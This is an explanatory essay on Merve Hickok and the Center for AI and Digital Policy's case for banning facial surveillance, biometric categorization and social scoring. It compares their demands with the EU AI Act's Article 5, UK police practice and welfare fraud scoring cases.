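# Merve Hickok and the Center for AI and Digital Policy on banning facial surveillance and social scoring

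## Who Hickok and CAIDP are, and why they want some uses of AI banned

Merve Hickok is a policy specialist who works on how artificial intelligence affects people's rights. She is president and policy director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research and advocacy organization in Washington, DC. CAIDP wants governments to regulate most AI and to ban some uses outright, mainly facial surveillance, biometric categorization and social scoring. Advocates call such a ban a red line, meaning that no safeguard would make the use acceptable.

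Hickok was responsible for recruitment technologies internationally at Bank of America Merrill Lynch. According to her *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023) to a House subcommittee, she left because she saw that such software could reject candidates for reasons unrelated to the job. She later found similar problems in lending, tenant screening and public services. She also founded the website AIethicist.org and teaches at the University of Michigan. Her title at CAIDP has varied. It is "Chairwoman and Research Director" in the testimony, and "President and Policy Director" in *Merve Hickok*, her biography on CAIDP's site, and on her Lawfare page. *AI Regulation* (2025), an event notice from MIDAS, the university's data science institute, gives two versions on one page.

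Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who has worked in technology policy for about 40 years, founded CAIDP in 2020 and is its executive director. The organization trains students and officials in AI policy and publishes a yearly report, *AI and Democratic Values* (the CAIDP Index), which ranks countries' AI policies. Hickok said in the Carnegie Council podcast *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* (2023) that the Index scored 75 countries on 12 metrics and sorted them into five tiers. CAIDP also advises UNESCO, the OECD, the European Union and the Council of Europe, and has submitted comments to the governments of Colombia, India and Lesotho.

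Much of the explicit argument for bans comes from Rotenberg and other CAIDP staff, and readers can easily credit Hickok with things she did not write.

### The three practices

CAIDP uses the term "facial surveillance" for the use of facial recognition to identify or track people on a mass scale, such as when a camera over a station entrance compares every commuter's face with a police watch list. The term doesn't cover unlocking a phone with your face, because that involves one person knowingly confirming who she is.

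Biometric categorization sorts people into groups, such as by race or religion, based on their face, voice or other bodily data. It doesn't require anyone's name. For example, a shop camera could guess each customer's ethnicity and alert a guard to some of them.

Social scoring means rating people on their behavior or personal characteristics in a way that leads to unfavorable treatment. For example, a city might take points off a resident for jaywalking and then move her down the queue for public housing.

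When CAIDP launched its campaign against facial surveillance, it cited research for the Index that had found the technology to be the most controversial application of AI and the one most closely associated with the denial of fundamental rights and the rule of law. But a government that jails its critics would presumably do so without cameras too, so this association can't show that a democracy should give up the technology. To show that, CAIDP needs an argument about facial surveillance itself.

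### The argument, and two claims to correct

CAIDP makes its case most fully in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, a short article by its associate director and its founder (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024). Hickok did not co-write it.

The argument starts from the claim that some uses of AI violate human rights by their nature, so better engineering can't fix them. A network that identifies everyone in a public square intrudes on them even if it never makes a mistake, and people who know the police can identify them may stay home from a demonstration. Randolph and Rotenberg don't develop this argument at length. They rely on Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who by their account called in 2019 for a ban on AI systems that fail to comply with human rights norms, and on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which they say "explicitly prohibited"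 AI for mass surveillance and social scoring.

Randolph and Rotenberg seem to have misdated Bachelet's call. In April 2019 she was asking for a "smart mix of measures" to regulate new technologies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights urges states to adopt "smart mix"* (2019). The call that fits their description came in September 2021, in her report on privacy in the digital age. There she asked governments to ban AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, according to Digital Watch's summary, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights calls for moratorium on AI systems*. The later date also weakens their claim that her call influenced UNESCO, because government experts had finished negotiating UNESCO's draft by the end of June 2021.

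Bachelet called for a ban on AI systems that are incompatible with human rights law. For remote biometric recognition in public spaces, she asked for a moratorium that would last until authorities could show, among other things, that they complied with privacy and data protection standards. So she backs CAIDP's principle, but she did not call for a permanent ban on facial recognition.

"Prohibited" is too strong a word for what UNESCO did. Its Recommendation says that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", which is advice and binds no government. UNESCO's own announcement said that the text "explicitly bans" both practices. Rotenberg's abstract for a later talk, TU Wien's *AI and the Global Call for Red Lines* (2025), says more carefully that UNESCO had "called for bans". The Recommendation still has political weight because UNESCO's 193 member states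 stood behind it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that an international campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, cites it when naming mass surveillance as a candidate for prohibition.

The next step in the argument is that if a practice is incompatible with human rights, rules about how to do it properly make it look respectable. Randolph and Rotenberg leave this mostly unsaid, but the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19 (2024) argues in a report on AI red lines that permissive regulation can encourage and legitimize the use it was meant to restrain. For example, police who had no clear authority to scan a crowd now have a procedure for doing it. This step depends on the previous one, though, because if safeguards *can* make a use acceptable, they ought to legitimize it.

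Randolph and Rotenberg also discuss impact assessments, the studies that an agency or company makes of a system's likely harms before using it. They argue that an assessment has no real consequence unless it contemplates a "go/ no go" outcome, which they call routine for environmental impact assessments. This seems right about AI but somewhat overstates the force of environmental assessments. The main US statute requires agencies to consider not going ahead with a project, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that it does not oblige them to choose that option. CAIDP's point therefore needs the stronger version, in which a bad enough finding stops the project.

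The article compares banning some uses of AI to banning consumer products, which regulators do routinely. In 1988 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts, a garden game with heavy pointed missiles, after what Randolph and Rotenberg describe as just a few deaths. The Food and Drug Administration likewise banned powdered medical gloves. The history of lawn darts supports the argument more than the article suggests, because the ban came after safeguards had failed. Federal rules had for years allowed the darts only as a game for adults, with warning labels, and children still got hurt.

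But Randolph and Rotenberg also mention cars, which kill far more people than lawn darts did. Governments test and inspect cars but still allow them, because they are very useful. The dispute is over whether facial recognition is more like a lawn dart or a car, and the comparison doesn't show which.

### What Hickok herself has argued

Hickok's own published case is narrower. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Rotenberg and Hickok (2022) backed a White House plan for an AI Bill of Rights and listed widespread surveillance among the risks, but they did not ask for a ban. On the Carnegie Council podcast, she said that some countries commit to human rights and then use mass surveillance or predictive policing, which are inconsistent with those commitments. "AI systems can undermine every single human right we have globally agreed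 on," she told the University of Michigan School of Information. That is a reason to worry about AI in general, but not a basis for choosing which uses to ban.

Hickok comes closest to drawing a red line in *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, a 2024 essay on government purchasing written with Evanna Hu. It opens with Randal Reid, a Black man whom police in Georgia arrested in 2022 for purse thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent a week in jail because a Louisiana sheriff's office had run surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which misidentified him.

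Hickok and Hu want US agencies to go through four steps before they buy an AI system:

1. Show that it works in the setting where the agency will use it, and works better than other methods.
2. Examine its design and assumptions for effects on communities.
3. Reduce any harms the examination foresees. If that is impossible, don't buy it.
4. Make sure the system is transparent enough for people to challenge its results in court.

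The third step is the kind of "no go" decision Randolph and Rotenberg describe, made separately for each purchase. Hickok and Hu also propose prohibiting all systems that rest on scientifically invalid premises. They name biometric categorization, emotion analysis and predictive policing, which in their view present spurious correlations as facts about a person.

The argument from invalidity is separate from the argument from incompatibility and, unlike it, fails once the software becomes accurate enough. A system that guessed ethnicity correctly every time would pass the scientific test and be more useful to a government that wanted to persecute a minority. ARTICLE 19 reports that campaigners warn each other about this, since a case built on error rates implies that fixing the errors would fix the problem. The invalidity argument is stronger against emotion recognition, because the doubt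 there is whether faces reveal inner states at all.

In the essay, Hickok and Hu do not include facial recognition on their own list of invalid systems, but they cite with approval European data protection authorities and UN High Commissioner Bachelet as calling for a ban on AI that identifies people in public spaces. Bachelet had called for a moratorium. Randolph and Rotenberg similarly blur the difference between advice and prohibition when they discuss UNESCO.

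### Why a ban goes further than the human-rights test

Human rights law already has a method for deciding when a government may intrude on privacy, which Bachelet's 2021 report for the United Nations sets out. A law must authorize the measure (legality). The measure must be necessary to achieve a legitimate goal, so the government has to ask whether it would work and whether something less invasive would work equally well. The harm must also be proportionate to the goal.

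A statute might authorize the station camera, and catching violent suspects is a legitimate goal. The government would then have to show that the camera catches suspects whom ordinary police work would miss, and that this justifies scanning tens of thousands of innocent commuters a day. It might fail to show either. It might succeed with a camera that runs for two hours near a credible bomb threat.

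The test can rule out whole classes of measures. The report's example is requiring telecommunications companies to retain everyone's communications data indiscriminately, which would be disproportionate whatever the details. According to GICJ, a human rights group in Geneva, former UN free expression expert Frank La Rue similarly held that blanket surveillance could never be compatible with human rights standards, while other interference had to be judged case by case.

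Global Partners Digital (2026) concludes that red lines "simply apply that same logic to AI," but this skips a step. Under case-by-case review, a future use might still be approved. A categorical ban rules that out, so it forbids some uses that a fair-minded judge would have allowed, unless every use would fail review anyway. That is plausible for identifying everybody in public all the time, but harder to believe of every use of a watch list.

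The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the use of facial recognition against a protester in *Glukhin v. Russia* in July 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had traveled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, and apparently used facial recognition to identify him and live cameras to locate him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. The European Court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and strongly criticized the use of such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester.

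The court condemned only that use of facial recognition, and expressly left open whether the technology could be justified in general. It accepted that fighting crime depends on modern techniques of identification. It also called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live recognition, so it assumed that some uses could be lawful with them. Supporters of a ban can fairly cite *Glukhin* as evidence of the harm, but not as support for banning the technology.

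### Regulation instead of a ban

The best argument for regulation starts with the emergencies in which a ban would rule out live facial recognition, such as a search for an abducted child on a station platform or a gunman who has left the scene and is boarding a train. A law could limit live recognition to such emergencies, require a judge's approval, and punish other uses. Abuses could still be struck down under the human-rights test. Bans have also proved fragile. ARTICLE 19 notes that some US cities have reversed theirs and that others contain exemptions, in some cases for criminal investigations, where a false match does the most damage. A less strict law may protect people better if a city council is less likely to repeal it after a serious crime.

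Amnesty International answers that no safeguards can prevent the harm, and cites its research in New York City, Hyderabad, the Occupied Palestinian Territories and elsewhere. That research is good evidence that abuses happen, but weaker evidence that no rules could stop them.

Hickok and Hu respond to a related objection that human rights requirements would raise costs and hand the market to China. They compare it to saying that planes should fly without seatbelts because it is simpler and more efficient. The comparison works well enough as a reply about cost, but it doesn't support a ban, because requiring seatbelts is a way of regulating planes, not banning them.

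A stronger reply is about who applies the rules. The cameras have to scan everybody to find one child, so the emergency exception requires the same network that the ban was meant to prevent. Once a city has paid for that network, it will face constant pressure to widen its use. Review after the fact also depends on somebody complaining, and people seldom learn that a system has scanned them. According to Hickok and Hu, Reid needed legal help just to find out that software had identified him.

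This reply is convincing about permanent live scanning of public places. It is less convincing about searching recorded footage for one suspect in a serious crime, even though that kind of search is what failed in Reid's case. A rule against arresting anyone on a software match alone would probably have kept him out of jail.

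## Facial surveillance and biometric categorization in EU law

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) forbids police to use live face scanning to identify people in public places, except for listed emergencies and serious crimes, but lets them search recorded footage under looser rules. CAIDP's demands did not depend on whether the footage was live or recorded.

### What CAIDP asked for

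The campaign predates CAIDP. In October 2019 the Public Voice, a civil society coalition, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which Rotenberg then led, appealed to the world's privacy commissioners at their conference in Tirana. According to EPIC's page *Ban Face Surveillance*, they wanted countries to suspend further deployment of facial recognition for mass surveillance, destroy unlawfully obtained data, study the risks, and write legal rules before deployment resumed. This was a moratorium, although the page also calls it a ban. When the commissioners adopted a milder resolution in 2020, CAIDP likewise wrote that they had "stopped short of endorsing a formal ban."

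On March 3, 2021, CAIDP backed a European Citizens' Initiative against biometric mass surveillance. The European Commission must answer such a petition if a million people sign it, but this one fell well short. According to the European Commission (2021), the organizers wanted a law to "permanently end" indiscriminate and arbitrarily targeted uses of biometric data. The ban would have covered companies as well as governments. *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Wahl, 2021) describes it as applying to systems insofar as they could lead to "unnecessary or disproportionate interference" with rights. Human rights law already forbids such interference, so the wording left room to argue about which systems would be banned.

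The AI Act that the Commission proposed that April banned live police identification but already contained exceptions. In June the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, asked in a joint opinion for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces in any context, whether by face, gait or voice. They also wanted to ban software that uses biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. CAIDP sent its own statement on the proposal on July 28. In October 2022 it opened a campaign page, "Ban Facial Surveillance Technology," which also covers "other forms of mass biometric identification."

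The data protection bodies' version is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on the word "mass." When police search a day's footage from a train station for one suspect, they compare his face with thousands of others, and CAIDP's wording doesn't settle whether that counts as "mass."

After the Act passed, CAIDP Europe, the organization's European branch, commented on the guidelines the Commission was preparing for Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. It asked the Commission to explicitly cover AI systems that private companies deploy and to recognize linguistic and cultural analysis as a possible way of inferring race. However, guidelines can only interpret a statute, and some of the most important limits here are in the text of Article 5 itself.

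### What Article 5 forbids

Four of the prohibitions concern biometrics. Only the last of them, on live police identification, was in the Commission's original draft.

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The US company Clearview AI built its database from web photos in this way. The ban has no exception for police, but it covers building or expanding a database and doesn't expressly mention searching an existing one.

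Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not ban them in shops, police interviews or border checks. The preamble cites doubts about the science, which was Hickok and Hu's reason for wanting to prohibit emotion analysis, but those doubts presumably apply at a border as much as in a classroom. The preamble also cites the power that employers and schools have over people, which better explains the narrower ban.

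Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that categorize individuals from their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover sorting people by age, sex or hair color, or software that estimates the makeup of a crowd without labeling anyone in it. The Act also exempts the labeling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and, in a loosely worded clause, "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement." The preamble gives the fairly harmless example of sorting images by hair or eye color, but the clause isn't limited to uses of that kind.

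This ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, which matters for CAIDP Europe's point about language. It covers software that guesses a speaker's race from her voice, but not software that guesses it from her surname or written dialect, however accurate or harmful that software is.

**Live identification, Article 5(1)(h).** Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The Act forbids police to do this in real time in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

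- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if national law punishes the offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

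Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an urgent case, they can start without permission if they request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

The European Parliament originally wanted an unconditional ban on live facial recognition, and Amnesty International blamed pressure from member states for its retreat. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, said the law had "taken steps to legalize live public facial recognition across the bloc," as Common Dreams reported. That is only partly right, because the exceptions give police no power by themselves. A member state must first pass its own law to allow live identification,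 and it can choose a stricter rule or a total ban. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) is more accurate in warning that the wide exceptions may legitimize such systems.

The larger gaps are the uses the Act doesn't cover. Article 5(1)(h) doesn't apply to private companies acting for themselves, or to post identification, the searching of recorded images afterwards. The whole Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. ECNL (2024), a European legal center for nonprofits, says that campaigners had aimed for a full prohibition on biometric surveillance and got a law with "major loopholes." They did get bans on scraping, emotion recognition and categorization, which the Commission had not proposed and which were added during the negotiations.

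### Dates, fines and the 2026 changes

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025, according to Privacy International's *Toward Regulation*. The Commission published its guidelines two days later. They aren't binding, but they help clarify when identification stops being live. Under the guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed her.

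Since August 2, 2025, a company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These are the largest fines in the Act, but they may never be imposed on those most likely to break the ban on live identification. That ban applies mainly to police, and the Act lets each member state decide whether and how much to fine its own public authorities.

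In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a first change to Article 5, adding a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They left the four biometric prohibitions unchanged. But the deal postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including its safeguards for searching recorded footage, from August 2026 to December 2027.

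### A camera at a demonstration

Suppose several thousand people march through a city center, past police cameras and a row of shops. The table compares four ways of using the pictures.

| Use | Under the demands for a ban | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Police match marchers' faces live against a watch list | CAIDP's campaign would forbid it | Forbidden, unless national law allows it for a listed purpose and a judge or independent authority approves |
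| Police search the footage the next day | CAIDP's campaign would forbid identifying the whole crowd; a search for one suspect is unclear | Allowed, with safeguards from December 2027 |
| A shop scans everyone who enters against its own list of suspected thieves | The campaign covers mass identification, and CAIDP Europe wanted private companies covered | Outside the ban on live identification; data protection law applies |
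| Software labels each marcher's likely ethnicity | The campaign page doesn't name it; Hickok and Hu would prohibit it | Forbidden if it infers race, though police may try to rely on the exemption |

The first two rows show how much depends on timing. Police may not use live facial recognition to find out who attended a demonstration, because attending one is not on the list of serious crimes. If they run the same software afterwards, Article 5 no longer applies, and the delay makes little difference to a protester because the police can still identify her. From December 2027 the high-risk rules will forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime or a genuine threat. They will also require police looking for a known suspect to seek authorization within 48 hours, though not when they are first trying to identify a suspect. Until then, protection comes from national law and the EU's data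 protection rules for police, which allow biometric identification only where strictly necessary.

A shop that scans customers' faces may be breaking EU law even if the AI Act doesn't prohibit the practice. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids using biometric data to identify people unless they consent or another exception applies. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a system that scanned customers to detect people under restraining orders. For shops, EU law as a whole is therefore closer in practice to what CAIDP demands than the AI Act alone is.

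In the last row, Article 5 lists "race" but not ethnic origin, which data protection law names separately. A vendor could try to exploit the difference by claiming that sorting marchers by apparent ethnicity has nothing to do with race, but a court would probably reject that claim.

### Hungary tests the ban

Hungary came close to this example in March 2025. Its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches under a child protection law and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Participants faced fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

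Live identification for this purpose would plainly have violated the Act, because attending a banned march is a petty offense, far below the four-year threshold. But the Hungarian procedure had police send images to a forensic institute for comparison, so the government could describe it as post identification. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and allied groups argued that the system could work fast enough to count as live. Under the guidelines' test, that would depend on whether an officer got a name back while the marcher was still in the street.

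Budapest Pride went ahead on June 28, 2025, hosted by the city's mayor and attended by well over 100,000 people. Police announced in July that they would not pursue the participants, but prosecutors later charged the mayor over his role in the march. By the day of the march, the Commission had said it was examining the Hungarian law but had not opened a case. The AI Act's prohibitions were already in force that day, but the fines for violating them would not apply for another five weeks.

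There is little sign that the AI Act protected the marchers. The size of the crowd more likely protected them, and people at a smaller march could not count on that. A ban on live identification without exceptions would not have helped much if the government could still claim to be searching recordings. On this point, the Hungarian case supports the broader demand of CAIDP and the data protection bodies.

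### The case from policing

The most detailed evidence against a ban comes from UK police forces, which the AI Act does not bind. The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal* reports that London's Metropolitan Police credits the technology with 2,100 arrests since 2024, including those of 100 sex offenders. The force's annual report for the year to September 2025 counted 962 arrests from about 3.1 million scanned faces, with ten false alerts. Under a ban, police would have had to make those arrests some other way or forgo them.

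The system raised ten false alerts in scans of 3.1 million faces, or about one for every 300,000 faces. It raised only about 2,000 alerts in all, so about one alert in 200 was wrong, which is still a low rate. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people, which is worrying, although ten cases are too few to measure the bias precisely.

The benefits are harder to measure. In Essex, police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one for about every 19,000 faces, according to Guardian figures cited in *England* (2026) by the civil liberties group Statewatch. London's annual figures work out to one arrest for about every 3,300 faces. Statewatch also reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, but the London force's own total implies at least 200 arrests in a typical four months, so the 44 may count something narrower.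 Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, said the technology was "nowhere near as effective as the police claim it is," according to Security Today's *AI facial recognition oversight lagging far behind technology, watchdogs warn in UK*. Arrest totals can't show how effective it is, because they don't show how many of these people police would have caught anyway.

Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, argues for regulation instead of a ban. In *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Gikay proposes national rules on who can go on a watch list and limits on where, when and in what circumstances police can use the technology. Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) asks for a "proportionate, evidence-based, and context-sensitive" framework. Britain has no statute specifically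 on police facial recognition, though the government plans one.

Opponents of facial recognition have often relied on mistakes such as the one that affected Shaun Thompson. The Metropolitan Police's system confused him with his brother, and officers held him for 30 minutes and tried to take his fingerprints, according to Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*. Thompson and Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the police in court and lost. Campaigners have warned each other that this argument will get weaker. The police say that in a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, their cameras scanned almost half a million people and produced one false alert. Statewatch points out that the force has not released the full evaluation.

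The better reply is that accuracy makes the surveillance more powerful, as it does with software that guesses ethnicity. The ACLU of Northern California argues that "even perfectly accurate facial recognition is anti-democratic at its core" because it lets a government track people's political activities without effort. The Hungarian law, for example, depended on a reliable list of marchers. British police used live facial recognition in a protest operation for the first time in May 2026, near a far-right march in London.

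Gikay's rules would address part of this. If the watch list contains only people wanted for violent crimes, the cameras identify nobody else, and an ordinary marcher has little to fear from them. But the cameras would work just as well with a different list, and in Hungary an ordinary vote in parliament was enough to change whom the police could look for. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how much one trusts future governments, which accuracy figures can't settle.

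### Why the United Kingdom ranks near the top of CAIDP's Index

Judging by its published metrics, CAIDP doesn't penalize British police for any of this in its own ranking. Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, places the United Kingdom in Tier I, the highest of five, with Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. He credits the UK for its AI Safety Institute, for hosting a global AI safety summit, and for signing the Council of Europe's AI treaty, none of which has to do with facial recognition.

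In the preface to the 2020 Index, the first edition, Rotenberg called face surveillance in public spaces "an Orwellian nightmare." That edition recommended that countries halt the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance. The 2022 edition repeated the recommendation under a finding that described facial surveillance as a "red line." The main recommendations of the 2025 edition call more generally for prohibitions on AI systems that undermine human rights and democratic values.

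Countries are scored on 12 metrics, including endorsing the OECD's AI principles, letting the public take part in policymaking, and having an independent AI agency. None of the metrics Rotenberg lists mentions facial recognition. The 2022 edition scored a country's respect for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by whether the organization Freedom House rated the country "Free," "Partly Free" or "Not Free." Under that method, police cameras would lower a democracy's score only if they changed its overall Freedom House rating.

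One metric does cover facial recognition, and it can help the United Kingdom. The 2022 edition began to count support for a resolution on facial recognition that the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators, adopted that year. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office co-sponsored it. The resolution lets organizations use the technology on a clear legal basis if they can show that the use is reasonable, necessary and proportionate, according to Biometric Update's *Global data privacy regulators set resolution on facial recognition at annual meeting*. A country can thus gain credit for supporting the conditional approach that CAIDP's campaign rejects.

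The most likely explanation for the United Kingdom's ranking is that the Index scores countries mostly on commitments and institutions, and the United Kingdom has plenty of both. The ranking doesn't mean that CAIDP approves of British police practices. Each country also gets a narrative chapter, and criticism there doesn't necessarily lower its score. Rotenberg acknowledged the basic difficulty in 2020: "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much."

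That difficulty doesn't fully excuse the omission, because it is fairly easy to find out whether a country's police scan crowds. CAIDP is also willing to let a single failing keep a country out of Tier I, since Rotenberg says that a country that excludes civil society from AI policy cannot reach it. CAIDP could apply the same rule to live facial recognition in public places, which would be more consistent with calling the practice a red line. The United Kingdom would then lose its place in Tier I, based on the evidence of its police operations.

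## Social scoring: the ban CAIDP wanted and the ban the EU adopted

The EU's ban on social scoring covers many more kinds of scores than the ban CAIDP first promoted, but it applies only when a score leads to unfair treatment. CAIDP's version comes from The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of 12 principles that predates CAIDP by two years. Randolph and Rotenberg call it "one of our earlier governance initiatives." CAIDP held a conference for the guidelines' fifth anniversary and invited new endorsements. Hickok is among the 2023 endorsers in CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023), and her website AIethicist.org is on the 2018 list of endorsers, so she has personally backed this ban.

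Two of the principles concern profiling and scoring. One reads, "No institution shall establish or maintain a secret profiling system." It applies to companies as well as governments, but a bank that tells its customers how it profiles them doesn't violate it. The other bars any national government from keeping "a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents."

The word "general-purpose" narrows the ban considerably. The Public Voice's draft, dated two weeks earlier, would have forbidden national governments to keep any score on their citizens, including a tax office's estimate of who is underreporting income. The final text covers only a single number used across different parts of a person's life, such as a rating that decides whether she gets a passport, an apartment and a place at university. It doesn't cover cities or companies. The Public Voice reasoned in its explanatory memorandum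 that competition and regulation could restrain private scores, while nothing could counterbalance a government's. That seems optimistic about competition, since a tenant can't choose which credit agency her landlord consults.

People now use "social scoring" much more loosely. Randolph and Rotenberg write that the Universal Guidelines prohibited social scoring. CAIDP Europe applies the term to an Austrian system for classifying job seekers and a Meta tool for targeting housing ads, neither of which is a general-purpose score kept by a national government.

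Even China may not have such a score. It announced its social credit system in 2014 as a plan to rate every citizen, but the system is far from fully implemented, according to the legal scholar Nathan Genicot in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*. It has no single national score and is mostly a collection of blacklists and compliance records, many of them about companies. Some cities have also run point schemes for residents. The best-known blacklist names people who defy court orders to pay their debts and stops them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. The Universal Guidelines would therefore probably not forbid China's actual system, though they would forbid the one many people imagine it has. The EU's ban might cover a travel restriction for debtors, but only if an AI system had scored them, and a list of court judgments can be compiled without AI.

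### What Article 5(1)(c) forbids

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. An AI system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time.
2. It relies on their social behavior, or on their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
3. The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavorable treatment.
4. That treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behavior.

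The first three conditions are easy to meet, judging by the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The time condition excludes little more than a one-off rating based on a single situation. "Social behavior" includes paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and "personal characteristics" include a person's income, address and type of car. Singling someone out for an extra inspection counts as unfavorable treatment, even if the inspector finds nothing. The ban can still apply when a human makes the final decision, as long as the score plays a sufficiently important role in it. Most disputes will therefore be about the fourth condition.

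The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only scores of people's "trustworthiness" that public authorities used or commissioned. The EU's data protection bodies asked for the ban to cover companies too. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, called for an all-out ban that September, according to the EESC's *AI in Europe*. The member states accepted the extension to companies in late 2022, and the Parliament did so in spring 2023. Genicot notes that there was little debate compared with the fight over live facial recognition. The final text also dropped the word "trustworthiness," so the ban can now cover a score that predicts how easily someone will find work.

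### Credit scores and welfare fraud

The European Commission allows ordinary credit scoring under the ban. A lender may score applicants on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances if the data is relevant and the lender follows consumer protection law. It may not decide on a housing loan by scoring unrelated personal characteristics. An insurer may not set life insurance premiums using unrelated spending data from the customer's bank, but it may charge a driver more if a device in her car shows that she speeds.

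The same approach applies to welfare fraud. An agency may estimate the risk of fraud from data it lawfully collected that is relevant to the benefit. It may not use facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or performance at work. If an inspector asks, the agency and the software's supplier must show that the practice is justified.

This test is easy to misstate. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a fraud score that uses data with "no connection to the persons," such as their ethnic origin. A person's ethnic origin is connected to her, but it has no connection to fraud.

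The European Commission also says that appropriate safeguards can help keep a system outside the ban, so Article 5(1)(c) works more like the case-by-case human-rights test than a red line in CAIDP's sense. The Universal Guidelines cover far less, but their ban on national scores has no exceptions.

Genicot sees the flexibility as an advantage because it lets people challenge disproportionate uses of scores that already exist in Europe. He argues that no score is "social" in itself, and that the same score can be lawful in one use and forbidden in another. His support for the Commission's reading isn't fully independent, because he sent a draft of his article to the team writing the guidelines, and they reused some of his statements.

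### What CAIDP Europe told the Dutch authority

On December 18, 2024, the Dutch data protection authority asked for comments on the ban, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. CAIDP's summary of CAIDP Europe's submission says the group asked the authority to keep the ban unambiguous and free of regulatory loopholes. The group recommended concrete criteria for identifying social scoring, independent review, clear rules on reusing data and stronger enforcement. Concrete criteria are probably the most useful of these, since the terms "unrelated" and "disproportionate" leave so much open.

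CAIDP Europe also worried about the ambiguity between known, inferred and predicted characteristics. For example, an agency may know a woman's address because she gave it, infer from her water use that a partner lives with her, and predict a 70 percent chance that she will misreport her income. Article 5(1)(c) covers all three, so relabeling one as another doesn't avoid the ban. The difference matters more when she wants to contest the score, because she can correct a wrong address but can hardly disprove a prediction.

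Another recommendation was to close loopholes in Article 6, which lets suppliers treat some systems in sensitive fields as not high-risk. This exemption is less relevant here because it doesn't cover systems that profile people, and nearly all such scores involve profiling.

CAIDP lists seven cases of concern, three of which involve European welfare agencies that looked for fraud or overpayments.

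In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims to check. The model took nationality into account and used postal codes in a way that disadvantaged poorer people and migrants, according to *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act* (2025), a paper by Liberties, a European civil liberties network. Officials stopped payments and demanded that families repay years of benefits, often over small mistakes. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

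The only figure the European Commission cites for the scandal is 232 families, from a 2017 report by the Dutch ombudsman. Those families came under suspicion because they used the same childminding agency, not because of their individual scores. Harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm, and banning only the algorithm would have left those rules in place.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year by their risk of fraud, using 315 pieces of information about each. The city suspended the model after its audit office criticized the model. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Wired later obtained it and found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's risk score.

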